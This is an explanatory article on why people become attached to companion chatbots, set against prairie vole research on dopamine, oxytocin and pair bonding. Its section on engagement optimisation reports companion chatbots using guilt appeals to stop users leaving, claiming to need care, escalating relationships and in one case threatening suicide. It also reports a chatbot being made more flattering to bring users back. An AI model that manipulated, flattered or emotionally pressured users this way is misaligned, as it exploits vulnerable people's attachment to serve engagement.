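# Attachment to companion chatbots and the neuroscience of pair bonding

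## The claim and the ideas it depends on

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI system that people use for an ongoing personal relationship rather than for a task. Companies build some chatbots, such as Replika and Character.AI, for this purpose, but many users make a companion out of a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT. Some users describe the relationship as friendship or love, and some grieve when the chatbot changes or disappears. One explanation of these attachments comes from research on the prairie vole, a small North American rodent that forms lasting pairs.

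Li, a 24-year-old postgraduate from Kunming in southwestern China, talked for about two years with a chatbot modelled on Scaramouche, a video game character, through an app called Doubao. According to Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026), she started in college as an outlet for stress and was soon chatting for more than five hours a day. She talked to him on the way home from the laboratory and imagined him beside her. She credits him with pulling her out of a spiral of self-doubt. In July 2026 new Chinese rules against services that induce emotional dependence took effect, and Doubao's owner, ByteDance, began closing the feature, which felt to Li like a breakup.

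Surveys don't measure how many people have a tie like Li's, because their questions cover something much broader. According to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026), 27% of adult American internet users have social or emotional interactions with AI. A third of that group, or about 9% of adult internet users, regard the chatbot as a friend. The polling firm YouGov interviewed more than 4,000 adults for the survey, Newsday reports. The 27% includes people who wanted entertainment or advice about a relationship with another human, according to Elon University's *Elon research on Americans’ use of AI companions*.

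The figure is higher among young people. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% of whom had used AI as a companion. In most countries, these users were more likely to give the companionship a medium rating than a high or low one. This differs from Li's experience, and neither percentage measures how many people are attached to a chatbot.

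### The argument in four steps

The vole explanation of ties like Li's goes as follows:

1. A prairie vole comes to prefer its partner because the partner's cues, such as its smell, have repeatedly coincided with reward.
2. Human attachment uses the same process.
3. A chatbot supplies reward and ties it to one recognisable partner, with a steady name, voice and manner.
4. Training for engagement strengthens that pairing of partner and reward.

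If all four hold, a company that trains its chatbot to keep people talking is also, knowingly or not, training it to act on the brain mechanisms of bonding. A looser version of this idea has already appeared in the press. In *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), a psychologist cites "feel-good hormones" to explain why users could not let go of GPT-4o, a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI retired in February 2026. The vole research is more specific, and following it requires some vocabulary.

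### The vole and its reward system

The prairie vole is a small rodent that lives in the grasslands of the American Midwest. Mated pairs share a nest, defend a territory and raise their young together. Scientific American's *Monogamous Prairie Voles Reveal the Neurobiology of Love* traces the research back to the ecologist Lowell Getz, who set traps in Illinois in the 1970s and kept catching the same male and female together. Such couples have a pair bond, which is a lasting, selective tie between two adult animals. Bonded animals prefer their partner and reject strangers.

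Sue Carter, a behavioural endocrinologist who worked with Getz, led the laboratory that developed the standard measure of this tie, the partner preference test. *Social Bonding*, a University of Oregon textbook chapter, describes the usual procedure. Two voles live together for 24 hours and mate. The experimenter then tethers the partner in one chamber and a stranger in another, and lets the test animal move between them and a third, empty chamber. Prairie voles spend more time with their partner than with the stranger, which researchers call a partner preference. Montane voles, a closely related species, spend most of the test alone. The test records where an animal spends its time but doesn't show what, if anything, it feels.

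Much of the work on how this preference arises concerns the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the forebrain involved in reward, motivation and learning. It is also involved in the pursuit of food and sex, so activity there alone cannot distinguish addiction from bonding, or either from the desire for food. Neuroscientists had long studied the region in connection with drug abuse. According to Scientific American, their discovery that monogamous voles have unusually many receptors there for bonding-related hormones led to headlines that love was addictive, a conclusion the discovery did not support.

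Dopamine is a chemical messenger between neurons, and in the accumbens it helps drive an animal towards what it seeks. In the vole work that Technology Networks describes, animals released more dopamine with their partner than with a stranger. Dopamine acts through receptors, which are proteins on the surface of cells. These fall into two main classes, D1 and D2, which affect bonding differently. Whether more dopamine strengthens a bond therefore depends on which receptors it acts on and when.

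Oxytocin is a hormone best known for its role in birth and nursing, but it also acts in the brain. Prairie voles have many oxytocin receptors in the accumbens, and drugs that block them there impair bonding. Yet voles that lack working oxytocin receptors eventually bond, according to The Transmitter, so the popular name "love hormone" is an exaggeration. Oxytocin also rises in people when they make eye contact with a puppy, so even if someone measured a rise in a chatbot user, it would be weak evidence of anything like a pair bond.

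A conditioned reward is a cue that has become attractive because it repeatedly occurred together with something rewarding. A cat, for example, learns to like the sound of a tin opener because food follows it. The leading account of vole bonding holds that a partner's features become attractive in the same way. Because those features belong to one individual, a general capacity for reward could produce a bond with that individual in particular.

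Researchers divide reward into wanting, the drive to seek an experience, and liking, the pleasure it gives. The two usually occur together, but a smoker can crave a cigarette and hardly enjoy it. Dopamine has more to do with wanting, so calling it a "feel-good" chemical is misleading. The distinction also matters when interpreting usage figures, because a person who opens a companion app more often each month may want it more but like it no more than before, or even less.

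### Attachment and its neighbours

Psychologists use "attachment" in a narrower sense than everyday speech does. The British psychologist John Bowlby and the American-Canadian psychologist Mary Ainsworth developed the idea to explain the tie between infants and those who care for them, and later researchers extended it to adults. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, sets out the four marks by which they recognise it:

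- Staying close: the person keeps seeking contact with the attachment figure, physical or psychological.
- Separation distress: absence or loss brings sadness, longing or agitation.
- Safe haven: the person turns to the figure for comfort when upset.
- Secure base: the figure's support gives the person confidence to explore and to act independently.

Li's account fits at least three of these. Rae, an American woman in BBC News' *She didn't expect to fall in love with a chatbot* (2026), is a better example of the secure base. She called her ChatGPT companion, Barry, her husband, and with Barry's encouragement she went to a music festival alone and got back in touch with her mother and sister after many years. De Freitas argues that users of companion chatbots show all four marks, though he concedes that the evidence for the secure base is the most tentative.

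"Pair bond" and "attachment" are used interchangeably in the argument from voles, but their meanings only overlap. An infant, for example, is attached to its mother without having a pair bond with her. The partner preference test measures closeness and selectivity but not whether a vole uses its partner as a secure base, so its results cover only part of what psychologists mean by attachment. Other vole behaviors can also be compared with human attachment. Voles become more anxious when separated from a partner, and they console a stressed partner by touch.

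Several other states can look like attachment from outside, especially to someone who sees only how many hours a person spends in an app.

Liking is the simplest of these ideas. People like many things that they would only be disappointed to lose and that they don't turn to when frightened or ashamed.

A habit is behaviour that a familiar setting triggers, such as opening an app on the bus. It can be frequent and hard to stop without involving a tie to any particular partner. Offering a good substitute helps distinguish habit from attachment. A person with a habit of evening chat should accept another chatbot that does the job equally well, whereas an attached person will feel that the replacement is the wrong one.

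One-sided ties to celebrities, which psychologists call parasocial, are harder to distinguish from ties to chatbots, because De Freitas accepts that they can involve attachment too. A fan knows a singer who does not know them, whereas a chatbot replies to what the user has just written and can produce appeals for care addressed to that user. De Freitas calls the tie to a chatbot reciprocal, meaning that its responses depend on what the user says, not that it has been found to care about the user.

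Addiction means craving and continued use in spite of harm, with poor control over stopping. It can occur together with attachment in the same person, as the case of Chen, a second user in the Sixth Tone story, suggests. She modelled a Doubao chatbot on her ex-boyfriend and exchanged over 35,000 messages with it. The reporters write that the chatting became an addiction, which is their word and not a clinician's diagnosis, and that it made her cling harder to the past. After the shutdown she paid for a new chatbot on another platform, modelled on the same man, but it never felt the same. If she had craved only the chatting, the replacement should have satisfied her. Her reaction therefore looks selective, though the replacement may have been a worse product.

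### What "engagement-optimised" can mean

A chatbot is engagement-optimised if its makers trained, selected or designed it to increase how long, how often or how persistently people use it.

A model is trained for engagement, in the strict sense, when its training objective includes a measure such as the length of a conversation or whether the user returns the next day. Developers reward outputs that score well on the objective, so training pushes the model towards whatever behaviour produces long conversations and return visits, whether or not anyone intended that behaviour.

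Selection works on finished models. A company may train several versions, test them on users, and release the one that brings the most people back. Over many rounds, this could make the released models more engaging even though engagement was never part of any version's training objective.

Product design does not have to involve changing the model. Staff decide when the app sends a notification, what information it keeps, what personality it presents and what happens when a user says goodbye.

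From outside, these are hard to tell apart. De Freitas cites an audit of five major companion platforms, all of which answered attempts to leave with manipulative messages, including guilt appeals such as "I exist solely for you, remember?" *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Hiniker, 2026) draws on diaries and interviews from 16 young adults in romantic relationships with AI companions. The companions coaxed users to keep talking, claimed to need their care and escalated the relationship unprompted. One threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship. Such behaviour is a form of relationship-seeking, which is chatbot behaviour that invites a personal bond, for instance through simulated emotion, self-disclosure or signs of personal investment.

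Hiniker attributes the pattern to design, and the commercial motive is clear, but diaries cannot show why a companion behaved as it did. A designer may have scripted the plea, or training may have favoured it. The model may also have learned it from love stories in its training text, without anyone aiming for engagement. The argument's fourth step is about how optimisation affects the bond, so it needs evidence of how a system was optimised as well as a record of its behaviour.

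General-purpose assistants complicate this further because people use them for both work and companionship. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (Nobre, 2026) studied people who choose them over roleplay apps for companionship. If a company tunes an assistant to bring back people who use it for tasks such as spreadsheets, the change will also reach users who are in love with it.

### Why each step needs its own evidence

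Because the four steps read smoothly in sequence, readers can easily overlook missing evidence for one step when the evidence for the previous step is strong.

Researchers cannot assume that pair bonding works in humans as it does in prairie voles, because the process does not carry over even to the closely related montane vole. The montane vole also has a nucleus accumbens, dopamine and oxytocin, but it does not form pairs. The difference seems to lie partly in where the receptors are. Researchers therefore have to look for the process in humans directly, and they have started to do so in part through brain imaging of people in love.

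Even if they find it, it would still be unclear whether a chatbot can set off the process, because vole bonds emerge after extensive mating and huddling, and a chatbot has no body or smell. People might also become attached to chatbots by some route that voles lack, such as through language or imagination, so Li's grief is evidence that she was attached but not evidence about her dopamine.

Attachment to a chatbot also isn't proof that optimisation produced it. Oman Observer's *She fell in love with ChatGPT. Then she ghosted it* (2025), a republished New York Times story, follows a woman called Ayrin, who in 2024 fell for Leo, a boyfriend she had created with a few lines in ChatGPT's settings. She spent up to 56 hours a week with it. Early in 2025, OpenAI made changes meant to keep users coming back daily, which made the chatbot more flattering. Ayrin found she could no longer trust Leo's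 advice, and by the end of March she was barely using ChatGPT. She was also making new human friends, so the changes may not fully explain why she used it less, and one case can't establish how they affected most users. Still, her attachment formed before the changes and faded after them, the reverse of what one would expect from the fourth step.

The worry about engagement could also be justified even if human bonding has little in common with that of voles. De Freitas reaches a similar worry from attachment theory alone. In his account, a companion that simulates distress at parting draws on the user's wish to look after someone in need, so leaving means both losing a comfort and abandoning a dependant.

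## How a prairie vole comes to prefer one partner

The first step of the argument is that a prairie vole learns to link its partner with reward. Most of the evidence for this comes from experiments in which researchers activated or blocked particular receptors while two voles were getting acquainted, then ran the partner preference test. These experiments are strong evidence that dopamine in the nucleus accumbens helps the preference form. They show less clearly what the vole learns, and later work on genetically altered voles has weakened the claims about oxytocin.

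### From first meeting to preference

Two voles meeting for the first time begin by sniffing each other. A rodent can learn another animal's species, sex, health and reproductive state from its smell, which also helps a vole tell individuals apart. The two then lie side by side and, once the female is in heat, mate.

Mating speeds up bonding, but voles can bond without it. *Social experience and social cohabitation with mating promote spinogenesis* (Castro, López-Quiroz and colleagues, 2025) reports that prairie voles form a stable bond after about six hours together if they mate and after about 24 hours if they don't. Males usually take longer than females, and the times vary between laboratories. So if reward creates the bond, some of that reward would have to come from huddling or simply having company rather than from sex.

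Walum and Young (2018), in *The neural mechanisms and circuitry of the pair bond*, set out the leading account of what happens in the brain meanwhile:

1. The olfactory bulb processes the partner's scent, and oxytocin helps that signal stand out from the background.
2. The amygdala, a region that helps to mark things as good or bad, forms a memory of the partner. In the hippocampus, which is important for memory in general, a group of neurons comes to represent that particular animal.
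3. During mating, neurons from the ventral tegmental area, a small region in the midbrain, release dopamine in the accumbens. Other neurons release oxytocin there and elsewhere.
4. The connections that carry the partner's identity into the accumbens are active while dopamine and oxytocin are present, and this strengthens them. Afterwards the partner's cues can engage the reward system by themselves.

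Touch probably increases oxytocin release further, since the two are associated in rats. Walum and Young offer the whole sequence as a hypothesis to guide research, based partly on experiments on mice. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how the vole brain produces a preference for one individual.

There is some physical evidence that connections in the accumbens change. Castro and colleagues counted dendritic spines, the tiny outgrowths on which neurons receive excitatory signals. Six females spent six hours with a male and mated with him. Another six could see, hear and smell a male through a perforated screen, and seven stayed with a familiar female. Two days later, both groups exposed to a male had denser spines in the accumbens than the third group. But six hours behind a screen is too short to produce a bond, so denser spines alone don't show that one has formed. The comparison females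 also hadn't met an unfamiliar vole, so novelty could account for some of the growth. The researchers didn't test any of the females for partner preference.

### Activating and blocking the receptors

Gingrich, Liu and colleagues (2000), in *Dopamine D2 Receptors in the Nucleus Accumbens Are Important for Social Attachment*, first measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens of female prairie voles, using a fine probe that samples the fluid between neurons. They gave five females oestrogen to bring them into heat and five others only oil, then put a male in the cage. The females in heat all mated, and their dopamine rose by 51% within 15 minutes and stayed up for the three hours of the recording. The others did not mate, and their dopamine rose by 18%, which could have been chance in so small a group. Females that mated more did not have a larger rise.

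To test whether the rise in dopamine during mating contributes to bonding, the team let females mate for 24 hours and injected the accumbens with a drug that blocks D2 dopamine receptors, once at the start and again halfway through. A female counted as having a partner preference if she spent more than twice as much time in contact with her partner as with the stranger. Eight of nine females that received a neutral fluid formed a preference, but only four of ten that received the D2 blocker did. Females given the blocker mated as often as the others and moved about as much during the test, so a loss of interest in sex or sluggishness doesn't explain the difference. When the team injected the same drug into a nearby part of the cortex, six of eight females still formed a preference.

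The last experiment in the series tried to produce a preference with a drug. The researchers housed each female with a male for six hours without mating, which in their colony was normally too short for a preference to form. Two of eight untreated females preferred the male afterwards. Females given 1 or 10 nanograms of quinpirole, which activates D2 receptors, spent significantly more time with him than with a stranger, so in these females the drug could substitute for mating.

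Males respond in a similar way. In *A critical role for nucleus accumbens dopamine in partner-preference formation* (2003), injecting the dopamine blocker haloperidol into the accumbens prevented males from forming a preference. Apomorphine, which activates both classes of dopamine receptor, induced a preference without mating in the accumbens but not in the neighbouring caudate putamen, which also has dopamine receptors.

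The accumbens has a core and a surrounding shell. In *Nucleus accumbens dopamine differentially mediates the formation and maintenance of monogamous pair bonds*, Aragona, Liu and colleagues (2006) narrowed dopamine's effect on partner preference to D2 receptors in the front part of the shell. As little as 0.04 nanograms of the D2 activator there gave males a preference after six hours with a partner, without mating. No dose worked in the core. Males given the drug in the rear of the shell showed no preference either, spending about 37 minutes with the partner and 39 with the stranger.

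Activating D1 receptors had the opposite effect. Males given a D1 activator formed no preference, whether they received it alone or with the D2 activator. The drug also prevented preferences from forming naturally. Males that received it before spending 24 hours with a female mated about as often as untreated males (5.4 bouts against 6.2) but did not prefer her afterwards. Aragona and colleagues infer that the drug disrupted the learning without affecting mating.

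The brain's own dopamine can reach both classes of receptor, so it is puzzling that mating produces a bond at all. The amount released may help explain this. Apomorphine promoted partner preference at low doses but not at high doses, and the researchers who found this suggested that the high doses also activated D1 receptors. If they are right, releasing more dopamine would not necessarily strengthen a bond and could even prevent one.

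Oxytocin is involved at the same site. Liu and Wang (2003), in *Nucleus accumbens oxytocin and dopamine interact to regulate pair bond formation*, again housed females with a male for six hours without mating. One nanogram of oxytocin in the accumbens led to a preference, though a tenth of that dose and ten times that dose did not. They then combined the drugs:

| Injection into the accumbens | Partner preference? |
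|---|---|
| D2 activator | Yes |
| D2 activator and oxytocin blocker | No |
| Oxytocin | Yes |
| Oxytocin and D2 blocker | No |
| Oxytocin and D1 blocker | Yes |

Neither chemical worked when the receptors for the other were blocked. Liu and Wang conclude that a female needs both kinds of receptor available at once to form a bond. They describe bonding as a natural case of reward learning, because mating is rewarding and leads to the bond.

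These experiments have two limitations. The oxytocin blocker stays on its receptors for at least 24 hours in vole brains, as Liu and Wang note, so it was still active during the partner preference test. A female that showed no preference may not have formed one, or she may have formed one and not acted on it. The groups were also small, often seven to twelve animals, and most of the comparisons were based only on one group reaching statistical significance and another not. That is weaker evidence than comparing the groups directly, as Gingrich and colleagues did with the D2 blocker. Still, the D2 result is unlikely to be a fluke, because it appeared in both sexes, in both directions and at a specific site.

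### Stimulating a pathway with light

Drugs act for hours, whereas a vole's encounters with its partner last seconds or minutes. In a 2017 Nature study, Elizabeth Amadei, Zack Johnson, Robert Liu and their colleagues at Emory University used a faster method, placing electrodes in the prefrontal cortex and accumbens of female prairie voles and recording while each female got to know a male. Stronger communication between the two regions predicted that a female would start huddling with her partner sooner (Emory University, 2017). The link was clearest just after the first mating. Females with stronger communication before they had met any male were also more inclined to huddle.

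To test whether the pathway causes any of this, the team put a light-sensitive protein from algae into it so that they could activate it with laser pulses. Popular Science's *Bonding with a partner could have unexpected rewards* reports that the researchers put a male under a cup, where the female could see, smell and hear him but not mate with him. They kept the meeting too short for a bond to form under normal conditions. Females whose pathway they stimulated rhythmically during the meeting later tended to prefer that male.

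This is the best evidence that activity in the circuit during an encounter changes how a vole later treats the individual it met. The effect required neither sex nor a drug that lingered into the test. But the experiment doesn't show how the stimulation worked. It may have felt rewarding, so that the female associated the male with reward, or it may have made her pay more attention to him and remember him better. The team did not measure dopamine or oxytocin but plans to do so next, according to Popular Science.

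Less is known about the cells that supply the dopamine. *Corticotropin-releasing factor and GABA in the ventral tegmental area modulate partner preference* (Gossman, Lowe and colleagues, 2024) cites only one earlier experiment on how the ventral tegmental area regulates bonding. In that experiment, males formed a preference after a brief courtship if researchers silenced either of two types of neuron in the area during the courtship.

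### What a simple learning rule can and can't produce

A standard rule from the psychology of learning helps to show how repeated pairing could build up a preference. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed in 1972 that animals learn from the gap between the reward they expect and the reward they get. For a single cue, the rule is

V ← V + α(λ − V)

V is the value that the cue has acquired so far, which is also how much reward the animal expects when it meets the cue. λ is the highest value that the reward can support. α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the remaining gap each pairing closes. Suppose that the cue is the scent of one particular male, that it starts with no value, and that α = 0.3 and λ = 1:

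| Pairing | Gap before (λ − V) | Change in V | V afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.83 |

These numbers illustrate the rule and are not fitted to vole data. A "pairing" here does not correspond to one mating or one hour together. Most of the learning happens early because each pairing leaves a smaller gap for the next one to close.

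The rule can also describe bonding without mating. If the vole learns less from a few hours of huddling than from a few hours of mating, α is smaller and the value climbs more slowly towards the same ceiling. With α = 0.1, the value takes 17 pairings instead of five to reach 0.83. The rule is hard to refute because some α will match almost any speed of bonding.

The rule explains exclusivity less well. If the female now has five equally rewarding encounters with a second male, B, his value rises through the same steps to 0.83, while the value of the first male, A, stays the same. She then finds both males equally attractive. If she had taken a partner preference test before meeting B, she would have chosen A, because his value was 0.83 and a stranger's was zero. She would therefore have passed the test even though nothing in the rule made her attachment exclusive.

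Rescorla and Wagner's full rule could solve this only while A is present. Under that rule, the animal compares the reward with the sum of the values of all the cues present. If A is there when the female first meets B, A's value of 0.83 already accounts for most of the reward, so B gains only about 0.05. If she met B alone, B would gain the full 0.30.

The rule does not produce hostility either. Bonded prairie voles attack strangers, but under the rule a stranger that a vole has never associated with anything good or bad has a value of zero, so she would be indifferent to him. The rule also assumes that the vole can tell individuals apart. A partner shares many features with every other vole of its sex, and any value attached to those features would make strangers more attractive too.

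### Whether the partner's scent comes to evoke more dopamine

If the partner becomes a conditioned reward, the reward system should respond more to the partner's cues as the bond forms. In *Different roles of D1/D2 medium spiny neurons in the nucleus accumbens*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2025) looked for this in male mandarin voles, a monogamous species from China whose males take five to seven days to form a preference. They gave the voles a sensor protein that glows in the presence of dopamine and recorded from the shell of the accumbens.

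After three days of living with a female, a male's dopamine rose by about the same amount whether he sniffed her or an unknown female. After seven days, it rose more when he sniffed his partner. Familiarity alone does not explain the change, because the researchers found no such difference between a male cagemate and an unknown male. The conditioned-reward account predicts this pattern. But the extra dopamine appeared at about the same time as the preference, so the recordings can't show which led to the other, or whether something else produced both.

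Zhang and colleagues also examined the neurons that dopamine acts on. Most output neurons in the accumbens carry mainly D1 or mainly D2 receptors, and dopamine tends to excite the D1 neurons and quieten the D2 neurons. After seven days, D2 neurons were quieter and D1 neurons more active when a male sniffed his partner than when he sniffed a stranger.

The team then added an artificial receptor to these neurons so that they could raise or lower the cells' activity with a daily drug. They targeted neurons that connect to the ventral pallidum, which receives much of the accumbens' output. Males with silenced D2 neurons preferred their partner after only three days, when untreated males did not yet have a preference. When the team activated the D2 neurons instead, males still had no preference after seven days.

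These results agree with the older drug experiments, in which activating D2 receptors promoted bonding. D2 receptors inhibit the neurons that carry them, so activating the receptors has the same effect as silencing the neurons. The D1 results agree in part. Activating D1 neurons prevented a partner preference, as the D1 drug had done in prairie voles, but silencing them had no clear effect.

Some of the findings don't yet fit together. D1 neurons were more active when a male sniffed his partner, but activating them with a drug stopped him from preferring her. Perhaps the timing matters, since the drug activates the neurons whether or not the partner is nearby, which could make their response to her less distinct from their response to other voles. D2 neurons were more active with the partner than with a stranger when the voles lay side by side, the opposite of what happened during sniffing,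 so low D2 activity can't simply be read as a sign of attraction.

### Voles that lack the oxytocin receptor

If Liu and Wang are right, a vole with no oxytocin receptors should not be able to bond. In *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles*, Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to breed such voles. They made three lines, each with a different mutation, and confirmed that a chemical that normally attaches to the receptor did not do so in these voles' brains. They then housed each mutant with a normal vole of the opposite sex for seven days and ran the partner preference test.

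Males and females of all three mutant lines preferred their partners about as strongly as normal voles did. They also generally attacked strangers more than partners, although the difference was not significant for the males of one line, a group of only eight animals. The result is well supported, since the largest comparison involved 27 mutant and 27 normal males, and the work spanned three laboratories and two test chamber designs.

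The researchers offer several possible reasons why voles born without the oxytocin receptor still bond, even though blocking it with drugs prevented bonding in earlier experiments. The drugs may also have acted on other receptors. Or voles that lack the receptor from conception may develop other ways of bonding, which an adult given a blocker has no time to do. The team looked for one such adjustment, a rise in oxytocin or the related hormone vasopressin, and did not find it, though they could not rule out subtler changes. Oxytocin can also act on a vasopressin receptor, which might be enough for bonding. Vasopressin is important for bonding in males. According to Walum and Young, blocking its receptor in the ventral pallidum stops male prairie voles from forming a preference, and adding the receptor there makes meadow voles, which do not normally form pairs, behave more like prairie voles.

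Stray effects of the drugs are unlikely to be the full explanation. Walum and Young also describe experiments in which researchers inhibited partner preference without a receptor-blocking drug, by using a virus to reduce the number of oxytocin receptors in the accumbens of females. Some form of compensation seems more plausible, but nobody has demonstrated it. Berendzen and colleagues propose testing for it by removing the receptor from particular brain regions in adults.

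Another possibility is that oxytocin affects how fast the bond forms. The drug experiments tested animals after six to 24 hours, near the earliest point at which a preference appears, so they could not distinguish a delayed preference from an absent one. Seven days would give a slower animal time to form one. Long, Hoglen and colleagues (2026), from one of the groups behind the knockout voles, take roughly this view in *Loss of oxytocin receptor function disrupts neural signatures of pair bonding*. They followed normal and mutant animals from the first meeting onwards while recording activity in the accumbens.

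The mutation had nearly opposite effects in the two sexes. Mutant females were less sociable than normal females when they first met a male, and their accumbens responded less when they sniffed his hindquarters. Six hours later, all ten preferred him to a stranger, and so did all eight normal females. The mutants also entered the stranger's chamber less often than normal females did.

Mutant males were more sociable than normal males towards a new female, and none of them attacked her. After five days with her, all ten normal males preferred their partner. Of the nine mutant males, five strongly preferred the partner and three strongly preferred the stranger. In the first half hour with their partner, those three had spent more time lying against her and less time sniffing her than the others had. Long and colleagues urge caution about that pattern because the groups were small.

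The researchers conclude that oxytocin signalling is not strictly necessary for a partner preference but may speed it up by making females readier to accept a mate and males less promiscuous. Their own data only partly support a speed-up. The mutant females showed no delay at six hours, and the evidence for a delay comes mainly from the group's earlier work. The three males that chose the stranger after five days also don't seem to have been merely slow to bond. It seems safer to say that the receptor makes bonding more reliable, at least in males, and that voles can also bond in other ways.

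The females in this study also took their test about two days before the researchers brought them into heat, so they had probably not mated yet. Gingrich's and Liu's experiments assumed that a preference could not form in six hours without mating. In this colony six hours was evidently long enough, which is a reason not to assume that the published times hold for the whole species.

### Which part of the bond reward explains

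The D2 finding is the most secure part of the account. Activating D2 receptors in the accumbens promotes a partner preference in female and male prairie voles, and silencing the neurons that have these receptors also promotes one in male mandarin voles. The knockout studies don't challenge this finding because they concern oxytocin. However, no comparable study has yet bred voles without D2 receptors, and the oxytocin research shows that drug and genetic studies can produce very different results.

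It is less certain that the preference is a conditioned reward in the strict sense. Most of the experiments measured where a vole spent its time after researchers had altered its brain chemistry during the first encounter. A vole might spend more time with its partner because the partner's scent has become rewarding, because D2 activation helped it recognise or remember the partner, or because familiar contact calms it. A more direct test would be to pair an arbitrary cue with reward and check whether the animal then seeks out whoever carries the cue, as researchers have done in rats with an added scent. The closest evidence in voles is that male mandarin voles release extra dopamine when they sniff their partner, a finding from seven animals.

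The conditioned-reward account, if it is right, explains only the preference for the partner, not the rejection of strangers that completes the bond. A day of mating was enough for the males that Aragona and colleagues studied to form a preference, but they rejected strangers only after living with the partner for longer. That rejection depended on D1 receptors, the same class that prevents a preference from forming.

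## What maintains a vole's bond and what happens when it ends

Blocking D2 receptors while two voles get acquainted can prevent a partner preference from forming, but does not remove one that already exists. Forming a bond, acting on it and defending it depend on partly different processes, and losing a partner also engages the brain's stress system. Anyone who claims that chatbots engage "the bonding pathway" therefore needs to specify which part of bonding they mean.

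### Working to reach a partner

Pierce, Protter and colleagues (2024), in *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects the selective nature of pair bonds*, gave 16 bonded voles drugs that block dopamine receptors and tested them in the first hour of a partner preference test, when the drugs were strongest. With D1 receptors blocked, the voles preferred their partner as much as they did after an injection of neutral fluid. With D2 receptors blocked, they preferred their partner slightly more, possibly because they moved around less.

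The partner preference test takes little effort, since a vole only has to walk into the next chamber. The team therefore taught 15 bonded females to press one lever to open a door to their partner and another to open a door to a stranger. The D1 blocker made the females press both levers less often and more slowly, but they went through an open door as quickly as usual. The D2 blocker had no effect on pressing. In another task, 12 bonded voles had to climb a mesh barrier to reach their partner, and again only the D1 blocker reduced their attempts. The same drug had made voles travel farther in the preference test, so sluggishness doesn't explain these results.

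Pierce and colleagues conclude that dopamine matters more for wanting company than for liking it. But the D1 blocker also reduced pressing to reach strangers, so it lowered the drive for company in general. The team injected the drugs into the body rather than the accumbens, so these experiments don't show where in the brain the drugs acted.

To measure dopamine directly, the team put a fluorescent sensor in the accumbens of 11 voles and again let them press levers for either their partner or a stranger. The voles pressed equally often for both, but released more dopamine when they pressed the partner's lever and when the partner's door opened. Sniffing the partner or huddling with it also released more dopamine than doing the same with a stranger, although fewer than ten animals contributed to each of these comparisons. Pressing for food released less dopamine than pressing for the partner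 and about as much as pressing for a stranger.

The number of lever presses alone did not show that these voles had a favourite. Effort can still be a sign of a bond. Beery, Lopez and colleagues (2021), in *Social selectivity and social motivation in voles*, found that female prairie voles worked harder to reach a familiar animal than an unfamiliar one. Pierce and colleagues suggest that voles press equally when access takes little effort and they don't have to choose. The link between effort and preference also differs by sex. According to *Sex differences in the reward value of familiar mates in prairie voles*, males worked as hard for an unfamiliar female as for their mate when only one was on offer, even though males clearly prefer their mate in the partner preference test.

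### Driving strangers away

A male prairie vole without a mate will approach an unfamiliar female and sniff her. After two weeks with a partner, he is likely to attack an unfamiliar female instead. To find a change in the brain that could explain this, Aragona and colleagues compared seven males that had lived with a female for two weeks and made her pregnant with six that had stayed with a brother. The paired males had about 60% more D1 receptor binding in the accumbens, a measure of how many receptors are there, but no more D2 binding. Males that had spent only 24 hours with a female showed no increase, even if they had mated. Mating during those 24 hours is enough to produce a partner preference, so the preference forms before the receptors change.

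The researchers then put an unfamiliar female in the cage of a bonded male for six minutes. Untreated males attacked her. Blocking D1 receptors in the accumbens abolished the attacks, though the 13 males that received this drug still investigated her. Blocking D2 receptors made no difference. Together with the work on lever pressing and bond formation, this gives the two classes of receptor quite different profiles:

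| Behaviour | With D1 receptors blocked | With D2 receptors blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Forming a partner preference | Unaffected | Prevented |
| Showing an existing preference | Unaffected | Unaffected or slightly stronger |
| Working to reach another vole | Reduced | Unaffected |
| Attacking strangers | Abolished | Unaffected |

The comparison is a rough one, because the experiments differed in the sex of the voles and in where the drug went.

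Since activating D1 receptors prevents a preference from forming, Aragona and colleagues propose that the extra receptors stop a bonded vole from bonding again. On their account, meeting a stranger releases dopamine, which acts on more D1 receptors than before and leads to an attack. The drug experiment shows that the attacks require D1 receptors, but not that they require the increase, because the drug blocked the original receptors as well as any new ones. Two of the seven paired males had no increase. The researchers suggest that such males may be the ones able to form a second bond, but did not test this.

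The later effects of D1 receptors seem to involve dynorphin, one of the brain's own opioids. The kappa-opioid receptors it acts on are associated with unpleasant states rather than pleasure. In *Dopamine and opioid systems interact within the nucleus accumbens*, Resendez, Keyes and colleagues (2016) injected a drug that activates these receptors into the accumbens of seven males, then put each with a female for an hour. The males behaved normally towards her, but when later given a choice between her and a stranger, they avoided her and spent their time with the stranger. Six untreated males had no preference.

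The team next studied voles that had lived with a mate for two weeks, with six or seven animals in each group. Blocking D1 receptors in the accumbens reduced attacks on intruders, as before. When the researchers also activated the kappa receptors, the attacks returned to normal. But when they blocked the kappa receptors, activating D1 receptors did not restore the attacks. This suggests that dopamine acts on D1 receptors first and that kappa receptors act later in the same pathway. The pattern was the same in males and females.

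These findings may help explain the hostility that the simple learning rule could not produce, because kappa receptors could give strangers a negative value. But a bonded vole attacks animals it has never met, so it can't have learned to dislike each one separately. The aversion must arise during the meeting, perhaps in response to any adult other than the partner. If so, reward from the partner and aversion to others both help maintain a pair bond, and a chatbot that supplied only reward would reproduce at most part of it.

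Drugs and partners both act on the reward system, but a bond can make a drug less appealing, which complicates the comparison between love and addiction. Resendez and colleagues gave male voles amphetamine in one of two chambers and later let them choose between the chambers. Males that had lived with a brother, an unfamiliar male or a female without ovaries came to prefer the drug chamber, but males with a pregnant partner did not. Blocking kappa receptors made the drug attractive to paired males again.

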